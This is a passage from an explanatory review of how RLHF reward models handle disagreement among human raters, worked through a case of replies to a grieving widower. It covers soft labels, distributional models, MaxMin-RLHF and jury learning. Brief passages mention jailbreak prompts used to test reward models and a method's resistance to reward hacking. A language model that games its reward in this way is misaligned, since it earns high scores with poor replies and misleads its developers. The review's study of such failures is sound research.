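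Developers can also collect slightly more information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common they are. How long a rater takes to choose may also hint at how strongly they feel.

### Consensus that a reward model can miss

In the Borda result, each reply can have any score, but a real reward model has to score every possible reply with one set of parameters, so votes about one prompt affect scores on another. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask whether such models meet two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires B to score higher than D if everyone prefers B to D. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majority's ranking whenever the majority has a consistent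 one that the model can express.

Pooling the votes on the four replies to the widower violates majority consistency, because C gets the highest score even though the majority ranks the replies A, C, B, D. The scores do satisfy Pareto optimality, as Borda counts always do. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training can violate both standards when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. A reward model could then prefer the bland condolence to reply C, even though all ten raters preferred C, because the features that distinguish the two replies matter more in other comparisons.

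Replacing the votes with majority winners doesn't solve this. Ge and colleagues show that any rule of this kind that depends only on the winner of each majority contest must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They design a rule that meets both standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more practical method that violates them less often than Bradley–Terry training does.

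These proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. They also assume fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole network. However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that later work extended the Pareto failure to richer models.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models treat pairs on which people disagree. They trained some models on majority labels and others on every rater's label, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets they had examined for causes of disagreement. They then compared the models' predictions on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

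On pairs where raters agreed, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured reply an average 79% chance of winning in MultiPref and 75% in HelpSteer2. Training on all the labels lowered these averages to 67% and 72%. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the models trained on all the labels were about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed. The extra labels had reduced the models' confidence in general, without helping them identify the pairs on which raters disagree.

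Models trained to predict scores had a similar problem. One trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels scored the two replies in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the better one. The average gap was still 1.34 points when each reply had a rater who significantly preferred it, and 0.86 points when most raters called the pair a tie.

The researchers also tested whether a small score gap predicted rater disagreement. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that divided raters has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, whichever labels they were trained on.

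In principle, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote could learn to give divided pairs nearly equal scores. One likely reason it didn't is that it scores each reply separately. If raters usually reward detail, a detailed reply gets a similar bonus even on a prompt where half of them would find the detail tiresome. These results show that training a single-score model on every vote is not enough to make its scores reflect disagreement. The prompts were mostly ordinary requests, so the results don't show how a reward model would score replies to a bereaved man.

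AI judges have much the same weakness. On MultiPref, the language model that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of pairs where raters were divided and 73% of pairs where they agreed. It did a little better on HelpSteer2, where the corresponding figures were 57% and 65%.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The main argument for averaging goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and voters err independently. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of 11 raters is right 75% of the time, and that of 101 raters 98% of the time.

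This argument is quite persuasive for ordinary prompts. Two raters typically agree about 73% of the time, as they would if each independently picked the better reply 84% of the time. A majority vote among three such raters would be right 93% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept a version of this argument. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of the variation is thought to be random. Favouring the majority removes noise where the variation is random.

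Emotionally charged prompts make each of the premises doubtful. One reply may do this widower the most good, but his message doesn't show whether he is suicidal, and another man with different needs could send the same message. The best reply for one might be wrong for the other, in which case no vote can pick a reply that is right for both. Raters may also disagree about what counts as doing good. Ge and colleagues object more generally that fitting one set of scores treats preferences as noisy estimates of a common truth, when people can legitimately differ in their values.

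Raters' errors are not independent when something misleads many of them at once. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on 80% of prompts, but only 20% of the time on the rest because of a shared misconception. Each rater is then right 60% of the time overall. But a larger panel would get the misleading prompts wrong more often, so its accuracy could never rise above 80%. A widespread belief that asking about suicide plants the idea would have this effect, as would instructions that lead every rater to overvalue a warm tone.

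Raters may also do no better than chance on the prompts that matter most. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 raters is right just 2% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found that people can prefer flattering advice, and lay raters may not notice when a reply endorses the writer's account of events. This doesn't prove that raters usually choose the worse reply, but the theorem supports majority voting only if they usually choose the better one, and there seems to be no evidence that they do for messages like the widower's.

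Even if all the premises held, a 6–4 vote would be weak evidence. If A and B were equally likely to be the better reply before the vote, and each rater was right 60% of the time, the vote would raise the chance that A was better from 50% to 69%. A model that gives A 98% of the time favors it far more strongly than the vote supports.

Averaging has other advantages that don't depend on the theorem. A developer can save money by giving each comparison to one rater, and needn't track who that was. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that with a single rater per comparison, RLHF does respect pairwise majorities. However, when only one vote is recorded, the majority is that vote, and on A against B it would favour B 40% of the time.

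Averaging also treats raters equally. Nobody has to judge whose opinion is more valuable, which can protect raters with inconvenient views from a developer who would otherwise discount them. But this equality covers only the raters, and Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people with a stake in how data is labelled are typically not the annotators.

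### A compromise that nobody holds

Jafari and colleagues objected to averaging their three psychiatrists' scores because the result didn't reflect anyone's clinical judgment. The same problem occurs in the worked case, where reply A has a mean of 3.8 even though every rater gave it either a 5 or a 2. Ranking the replies by mean score also puts C first, A and B tied for second, and D last, an order that none of the ten raters shares.

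This is a fair criticism of the mean as a description of the ratings. Someone who saw only that A and B both scored 3.8 would think they were interchangeable, even though every rater scored them at least two points apart. The criticism is weaker when the mean is used to choose a reply. The widower receives only one reply, and C is a sensible choice because all ten raters think it is good, even if it is nobody's favourite.

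Averaging is more dangerous when a compromise is worse than either position. Some raters want the reply to ask about suicide plainly, and others want it to leave the subject alone. A reward model trained on their average scores might favour a reply that hints at suicide without asking, which could alarm a grieving man and still fail to identify a suicidal one. Raters may never have scored such a reply, so the result depends on how the reward model generalizes. Developers can check by having raters score the replies the tuned model produces.

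Majority votes on separate questions can contradict each other, even though each verdict is the view of most raters. Suppose three raters agree that a reply should ask about suicide if, and only if, the man may be in danger and asking would help him. The first rater believes both. The second thinks he may be in danger but that asking wouldn't help. The third thinks asking would help if he were in danger, but that he isn't. Majorities agree that he may be in danger and that asking would help, yet two of the three oppose asking. A developer who trained a model on the majority answer to each question would be teaching it an inconsistent set of views that none of the three raters holds.

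## Predicting the spread of judgments

A developer can train a model to predict how people will divide over a reply, rather than average the ten raters' judgments. In principle, this would distinguish the widower's message from a prompt on which everyone agrees. Researchers have tried several methods, but the methods don't all predict the same thing, and their predictions are only modestly accurate so far.

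### What a model could predict

A model can predict the vote share for a pair, the spread of scores for a reply, or each rater's own judgment.

In the worked case, A gets 60% of the votes whether its opponent is B, C or D. The standard deviation of the scores (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the mean) is 1.5 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.5 for D and 0 for C, so it shows that all ten raters scored C the same, which the vote shares don't. A developer needs the individual judgments to see that the same four raters prefer B, C and D to A, because neither measure shows this.

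A 60–40 split between two replies can come from indecision as well as firm disagreement. Ten undecided raters who each choose reply A 60% of the time will split 6–4 on average, just like six raters who always choose A and four who always choose B. If the developer repeats the question, an undecided rater gives the same answer only 52% of the time, while a firm rater always does. The Bradley–Terry score gap is 0.405 in both cases because it depends only on the share of raters choosing each reply. But undecided raters would probably accept either reply, and firm raters might not.

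### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the vote share as the training target. For A against B, the loss is

loss = −0.6 × log P(A preferred to B) − 0.4 × log P(B preferred to A)

where the Bradley–Terry formula supplies both probabilities. As the score gap grows, the loss changes at a rate of P(A preferred to B) − 0.6. It therefore stops falling when the predicted probability reaches 0.6, at a gap of 0.405. With a majority label, only the first term remains, with a weight of 1 instead of 0.6.

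| Score gap (A minus B) | Loss with soft label | Loss with majority label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.405 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

When a model is trained only on the majority label for each pair, no finite gap between the two replies' scores is best, because a larger gap always fits the label better. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that the same problem arises when only one person judges each pair. In practice the gap stays finite, partly because a neural network tends to give similar replies similar scores.

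Training on all ten votes separately leads to the same gap as training on the soft label. With six votes for A and four for B, the summed loss is exactly ten times the soft-label loss, so both are lowest at a gap of 0.405. The only difference is that separate votes give a pair with five raters more weight than a pair with three, while soft labels weight all pairs equally. Zhang and colleagues found that training on every vote didn't help Bradley–Terry models identify divided pairs, and there is little reason to expect soft labels to do better.

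Soft labels haven't reliably helped models pick the better reply either. Kaufmann and colleagues turned the agreement among MultiPref's four raters into soft labels and trained reward models on them 30 times with different splits of the data. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, was 0.5 percentage points higher than when they trained on one rater's choice per pair. With a second kind of soft label, it was 0.4 points lower than that baseline. Chance could easily explain either difference, and the researchers concluded that soft labels can be difficult to use effectively.

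Their own method, ResponseRank, uses the same agreement scores only to sort a small group of pairs from most to least agreement. It then trains the model to give larger score gaps to the pairs nearer the top. This raised accuracy from 52.6% to 55.6%. Ranking pairs by how long raters took gave worse results than ordinary training, so response time seems a poor guide to how strongly people feel, at least in MultiPref, where raters also had to justify their choices.

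ResponseRank treats agreement as a sign of strong preference, which is questionable on emotionally charged prompts. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, and votes for the other reply count as negative. The agreement score is the total divided by the number of raters. If six raters clearly prefer A and four clearly prefer B, the score is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. If four raters slightly prefer A and six call it a tie, the score is also 0.2. ResponseRank would therefore rank a sharp split and near-indifference as equally weak preferences.

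Soft labels may be more useful for getting probabilities right. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared them with majority labels on PPE-P, another benchmark for reward models. Soft labels lowered the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.295 to 0.236 for models trained on MultiPref and from 0.285 to 0.267 for models trained on a related dataset, HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, they lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7% with MultiPref and raised it from 77.7% to 79.4% with HelpSteer3.

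### Few votes per item

When a pair has only a few votes, its soft label is a rough estimate that training treats as exact. A developer could instead train on one vote at a time. On each pass through the data, the widower's prompt would come with a single winner, A in six passes out of ten and B in the other four. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that drawing a vote at random on each pass gives the same loss on average as the soft label. The order of the votes only adds noise to training, mostly where raters disagree.

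They tested both methods on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. The table shows the error in the predicted distribution of human labels, where lower is better.

| Votes per photograph | Soft labels | One vote drawn at random per pass | Cycling through the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
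| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes did slightly better every time, but each figure averages only five training runs, too few for a convincing significance test given the number of comparisons. With all the available votes, the random draw and soft labels did equally well, at about 0.51, while majority labels scored 0.73. Keeping the votes therefore mattered much more than how the model received them. People mostly disagree about a blurry photograph because they can't tell what it shows, so it is an open question whether single votes would also help when people disagree about values.

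### One output per rater

A per-rater model predicts each rater's judgment. In 2022, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this with a shared network that had a separate output for each rater. Each vote trains the shared part and the output of the rater who cast it, while missing votes have no effect. If the outputs for six raters favour A and those for four favour B, the developer can see both the split and who is on each side. Such a model can also distinguish raters with firm preferences from undecided ones, since the predicted probability should be near 0 or 1 for a firm rater and closer to 0.5 for an undecided one.

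*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with an ensemble that has a separate model for each rater, using four datasets on hate speech, abusive language, irony and the stance that articles take on controversial topics. Soft labels matched the raters' distribution most closely on all four. On hate speech, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.052 for soft labels, 0.264 for the ensemble and 0.388 for a model trained on majority labels.

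This is weak evidence against per-rater models, because the ensemble seems to have learned almost nothing about hate speech. Its accuracy was 91.5% and its macro-F1, which averages performance on hateful and harmless posts, was 47.8%. A program that labeled every post harmless would get the same two scores. About three of the 18 raters labeled each post, so a typical rater's model had only a sixth of the posts to learn from. The shortage of data would have affected a shared network less.

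Having too little data per rater is an even bigger problem for rare subjects. MultiPref's 227 raters judged an average of 184 pairs each. If one pair in a hundred involved a message like the widower's, a typical rater would have judged about two. A per-rater model would have to infer the person's view of grief from their judgments of other things. It also can't predict the views of people who weren't in the training data, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details made almost no difference to predictions for such people.

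### A mean and a variance

A distributional reward model describes how people in general would score a reply, without identifying them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed replacing the single score with a distribution. In the most common version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, and treats a rater's score as a random draw from a bell curve with those values. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

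P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A wider spread pulls the prediction towards 50% even when the means are far apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic that combined two sets of comparisons. Raters were instructed to prefer helpful and honest replies in one set, and replies that didn't comply with harmful requests in the other. The model's input didn't identify which set a comparison came from, but the model predicted greater uncertainty where the two goals conflicted. This is encouraging, although the conflict came from the developers' instructions. Differences between people who follow the same instructions could be harder to detect.

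Zhang and colleagues added information about how strongly raters preferred one reply over the other. Their model treats the difference between a rater's scores for two replies as a draw from a bell curve. A difference within half a point of zero is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares of these answers match the raters' answers as closely as possible.

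Suppose two pairs of replies both have an average difference of zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2.4, as it is for A and B, the model predicts that 16% will call a tie, 27% will significantly prefer one reply, and 27% will significantly prefer the other. A Bradley–Terry model would give the replies in each pair equal scores.

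However, the model can't fully represent the dispute over A and B. The raters who score A highest score B lowest, which widens the differences between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues allow for a correlation between a rater's two scores but estimate it from the share of ties, so it can never be negative. Even with the correct spread for each reply, their model would predict that only 20% of raters significantly prefer A and 20% significantly prefer B, but the true figures are 60% and 40%.

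They also trained a model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It could represent reply A's scores exactly, as a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 2, whereas a bell curve with the same mean and spread puts half its probability between 2.8 and 4.8, where there are no scores. But they measure how divisive a reply is by multiplying the probability of a 1 by that of a 5. Nobody gave A a 1, so its measured divisiveness would be zero even if the model predicted its scores perfectly.

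The table shows how well the models picked the reply that raters preferred, and how well they distinguished pairs that strongly divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed. The second measure is AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
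| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, wins only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 0.16 in AUROC over standard reward models. This is a real gain with almost no loss of accuracy, but the standard models did slightly worse than guessing on this measure. Suppose 15% of pairs are strongly divided and a developer uses a model with an AUROC of 0.65 to flag the 10% that look most divisive. If the model's ratings follow bell curves of equal width for divided and undivided pairs, it would find about one in five of the divided pairs, and around 70% of its flags would be false alarms.

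### Why comparisons can't fix the variance

A more basic problem with a mean-and-variance model is that votes without information about strength of preference cannot determine the scale of its scores. If A's mean is 0.36 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives A a 60% chance of winning. If A's mean is 3.6 higher and both standard deviations are 10, the chance is still 60%. Both descriptions predict the same votes, so collecting more votes cannot show which is right.

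Fang and colleagues prove that, in general, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. Since raters compare only replies to the same prompt, that number could differ for each prompt. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether people are more divided over the widower's message than over a recipe. In practice, the network's architecture and training would influence the answer. When the researchers trained such a model on comparisons alone, its predicted spreads were closely tied to its predicted means, which suggests it hadn't learned to separate disagreement from quality.

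Their solution is to ask whether each reply clears two fixed bars, or anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good". If z(low) and z(high) are the points on a standard bell curve below which the shares of raters passing the reply at each bar fall, then

σ = (high bar − low bar) / (z(low) − z(high))

Suppose the bars are at 2.5 and 3.5 on the five-point scale. If 84% of raters put a reply above the low bar and 50% above the high one, z(low) is 1 and z(high) is 0, so σ is 1. If only 69% put it above the low bar, z(low) is 0.5 and σ is 2. Once the developer knows σ, it can calculate the mean from either bar.

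The formula fails for Reply A because the same 60% of raters put it above both bars, which makes the formula divide by zero. A bell curve would always place some raters between the bars, but these raters fall into two camps with nobody between the bars. The method works best when opinions vary gradually and worst when they are polarized.

The anchored models did well on RewardBench, where one trained on MultiPref scored 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same soft labels. On PPE-P, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. The anchor labels came from other AI models instead of people, so part of the gain on RewardBench could reflect extra information from a stronger judge. In a simulation where the true spread was known, training with anchors recovered it. But the main tests on real data measured how well the models predicted preferences,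 and good scores on them don't establish that the predicted spread matches how much people disagree.

### Asking a language model how people will divide

A developer could skip the special training and ask a language model what percentage of raters would choose each answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They also trained two much smaller models directly on raters' vote shares. Their main measure was the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The table gives the best result of each kind.

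| What raters judged | Small model trained on vote shares | Prompted language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Negative emotion in a post | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Positive emotion in a post | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous emotion in a post | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Rater disagreement is fairly predictable for hate speech and negative emotion, but much less so for chatbot replies, the task closest to preference learning. For chatbot replies, a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how divided raters were. That figure overstates typical performance because it is the best result from many models and prompts.

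Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on the most contested items, winning only 18% of matched comparisons. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because asking the chat models to think step by step usually improved their predictions. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the models trained on checkable answers tended to assume everyone would apply the rating guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered how people's backgrounds might differ.

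None of the prompted models did well on the contested HelpSteer2 items. Between a third and a half of raters were in the minority on each of these items, so always answering "50%" could never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points. The best prompted model was wrong by an average of 18 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model had no indication that every item was contested, but developers need a model that can recognize contested items. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Among the models tested, larger size improved predictions of the majority's answer more consistently than predictions of disagreement.

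### How little five votes reveal

Some of these poor scores come from the data, because most datasets have three to five raters per item, far too few to measure a split precisely. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share in the wider population when 60% of an item's raters vote the same way.

| Votes for A | Compatible shares in the population |
| --- | --- |
| 3 out of 5 | 15% to 95% |
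| 6 out of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 60 out of 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 600 out of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

A 3–2 vote can come from a population where nearly everyone prefers A or one where a large majority prefers B. If the population is split 60–40, three randomly chosen raters will still all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree 9% of the time. A test would then count the pair as undisputed and penalize a model that correctly predicted a split, so even a perfect model would not get a perfect score.

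A model can partly make up for small panels by learning from similar prompts. Five votes on each of 200 messages from bereaved people would give a good estimate of how divided raters are over such messages on average. The estimate would be much less reliable for this widower's message, whose wording might make raters more worried about suicide than most such messages do. Prompts like his are also rare, and if the training data contains few of them, the predicted spread may mostly reflect the lack of data rather than real disagreement between people. A developer can't tell the two apart from the spread alone.

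The studies in this section give no separate results for replies to people in distress, so it is unclear whether predictions would be better or worse for those replies. Finding out would require a test set with many more raters per reply. Such a dataset is feasible, since more than 100 people judged every conversation in part of DICES. With 100 raters per pair, the roughly 42,000 judgments in MultiPref would cover about 420 pairs. That would be few for training a reward model but enough to check whether one can tell a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split.

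## Choosing one reply when judgments are spread

The widower gets only one reply. Even with a perfect prediction of the ten raters' scores, choosing that reply would require a further rule, and different rules serve different people.

### Three aims for a pluralistic model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims a developer might have for a model whose users hold different values. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas the public considers acceptable), presents every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, though developers can still exclude unsafe answers. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as a culture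 or a moral theory. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Covering every view works for a question like whether assisted dying should be legal, because one reply can set out several positions. But the widower didn't ask for a range of opinions, and telling him that some people would ask about suicide and others wouldn't is accurate but doesn't help him. A reply also can't both give a crisis line and leave it out. Reply C comes closest to covering every view because it both acknowledges his grief and asks whether he is safe, which are compatible.

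Later work has made replies that cover several views easier to produce. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training already allows for such replies, since long ones tend to include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to write them, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to merge their answers. A survey of opinions is still not a good reply to a bereaved man. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance if developers draw the Overton window badly.

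Steering requires a perspective to steer towards, and the widower hasn't stated one. The model could ask whether he wants practical help or just company, but a man hiding suicidal thoughts might well choose company. Guessing his perspective from his age or background risks stereotyping him, which Sorensen and colleagues warn can happen when developers define groups too broadly.

Matching the population's shares is the worst fit. If the model copied the ten raters' first choices, it would give A to 60% of the men who send this message and B to the other 40%. It would never give C, because C is no rater's first choice, even though every rater scores C at 4 and this random mix of A and B averages 3.8. Suppose again that 20% of the senders are in danger. Then about 80 of every 1,000 senders would be men in danger who, by chance, got a reply without a crisis line.

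Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is unsuitable where a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour, and intend it for other uses, such as simulating survey respondents. In their 2024 tests, preference tuning usually moved models away from the public's answers. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 would be a perfect match. This is a serious defect in a model meant to simulate the public, but a reply to a grieving man doesn't need to represent the range of public opinion.

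### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose judging a model by the group it serves worst. Training maximises

lowest group's average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

If the widower's message were the only prompt and the distance term were negligible, this would select C, because its lowest score from either group is 4, compared with 3 for B and 2 for both A and D.

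The ordinary mean also selects C at 6–4, so that split doesn't show what the max-min rule adds. At 7–3, A's mean rises to 4.1 and overtakes C's, but the max-min rule still selects C. It would do the same at 99–1 because it ignores group size. Choosing C over A lowers the score by one point for each person in the majority and raises it by two for each person in the minority. That is reasonable at 7–3 but much harder to defend at 99–1, where 99 people lose a point so that one can gain two.

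*MPO* (2025) shows that the rule amounts to a weighted average of the groups' scores, with the weights chosen to make the result as low as possible. In the worked case, C scores at least as high as every other reply whenever the group of six gets between 50% and 67% of the weight.

To apply the rule, the developer first has to find the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues start with two or more reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They retrain each reward model on its own raters' data and repeat until the assignments stop changing. At each step of tuning the language model, they find the group with the lowest average score and move the model towards that group's preferences.

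Because that average covers all prompts and messages like the widower's are rare, a group that gets good replies about recipes and bad ones about bereavement may not count as badly served. The rule can also favour choosing between replies at random. If A and B were the only candidates, the best model would give A 40% of the time and B 60%, since each group's average score would then be 3.8.

The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% were for short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted only 42% of the minority's choices, which is worse than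 random guessing. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the untuned one by the minority's standards, for three pairs of groups.

| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model, groups mixed 10 to 1 | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Single reward model, groups mixed equally | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60% | 56% | 56% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained its reward models on equal amounts of data from each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Balancing the data accounts for about half to four-fifths of the minority's gain over the top row. The remaining two to eight points could be chance, because the test had only 50 prompts. Real raters would also be harder to sort into groups than GPT-4 following two sets of instructions.

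### Penalising spread

A developer can also mark down replies that divide people:

score = mean − λ × standard deviation

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a version of this rule that ranks replies by a low percentile of the predicted scores. For a bell curve, the first percentile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
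| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 3.80 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| Standard deviation | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 2.33 | 2.82 | 4.00 | 1.91 |
| Mean minus 2.33 standard deviations | 0.38 | 1.52 | 4.00 | 1.26 |

C ranks first whatever the penalty, but the order of the other replies changes. Any penalty puts B ahead of A, and once λ exceeds about 1.43, the bland condolence also ranks above A. If the language model had not produced C, B would be chosen under any penalty, although it gives no crisis line.

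This is awkward because the best-known evidence for the rule is about safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful reply, to test reward models trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted the probability of each score did so on 32% when it ranked replies by their mean score, but on only 13% when it ranked them by the first percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

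The penalty worked there because the harmful replies were the contested ones. Instructions for cutting down a stop sign score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so their predicted spread is wide. In the widower's case, the most contested reply asks outright about suicide, so the penalty would discourage that reply too. Penalizing spread makes a model safer only if the replies that divide raters are also the dangerous ones.

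Work from 2026 has refined the method. Fang and colleagues, whose anchor questions help to pin down the scale of the spread, found that their model also resisted reward hacking better, meaning that the language model was less able to earn high scores with poor replies. The method still worked with half of the anchor data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) addresses the size of the penalty, which developers would otherwise have to tune. It derives the score

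−β × log(average of exp(−reward/β))

where β is the same number that sets the pull towards the starting model. For a bell curve, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

The bell-curve version is inaccurate when raters form two camps. If the developer uses the raters' scores as rewards and sets β to 0.1, this version gives A a score of −7.0, although nobody rated A below 2. The full formula gives 2.09, just above the lower camp's score, so at this setting it is nearly the same as protecting the worst-off group. The derivation also concerns uncertainty about the reward, which more data would reduce, but hiring more raters wouldn't remove a 6–4 split.

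Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply the same formula to separate criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, so that a good score on one can't hide a failure on another. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, their largest model scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for a method that averages the criteria. But training on a single overall judgment scored 0.242, and the gap between 0.242 and 0.254 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

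Their test of noisy data matters more for rater disagreement. When they replaced one criterion's labels with random noise, a strict worst-case rule gave that criterion 2.1 times its equal share of influence, while the softer formula gave it 1.2 times. A careless rater could gain influence in the same way. If one of the ten raters mistakenly gave C a 1, a rule based on the lowest individual score would switch to B. Averaging within groups first would prevent this, because C's lower group average would still be at least 3.25, compared with 3 for B.

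### Letting a chosen panel decide

In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer decides openly whose judgment counts. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new text. The developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men, and the system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their judgments and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result.

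In the worked case, the chosen reply depends on the jury's composition. Suppose each of twelve jurors scores the replies either like the six raters or like the four. A has the highest average if nine or more jurors score like the six, C does if seven do, and B does if five or fewer do. Six and eight produce ties. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Here, it would show that a 7–5 jury is only two seats away from choosing either A or B.

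In a test on toxic comments, the system's predictions of how familiar raters would rate new comments were off by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so much of the gain came from learning about individuals. Eighteen online moderators then designed juries. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment shows that the choice of jury matters, but it can't show that the new classifications were better, because the method assumes there is no agreed right answer.

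Juries can also vary with the subject. A developer might reserve seats for bereaved people when the prompt is about grief, provided that the dataset includes enough of them and records their experience. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the developer must still choose how to combine the jurors' scores. They describe a family of rules:

(average of score^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

The formula gives the mean when α is 0 and approaches the lowest score as α grows. (The geometric mean replaces it when α is 1.) Reply A's score falls from 3.8 when α is 0 to 3.1 when α is 2, and approaches 2 as α grows further. Even with a carefully balanced jury, someone therefore still has to choose between serving most people and protecting the few.

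More recent work avoids sorting people into groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters. The developer still has to decide how to use the set. Options include showing several replies, writing a consensus statement, picking the model that best suits the user or choosing one at random.

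### Personalised reward models

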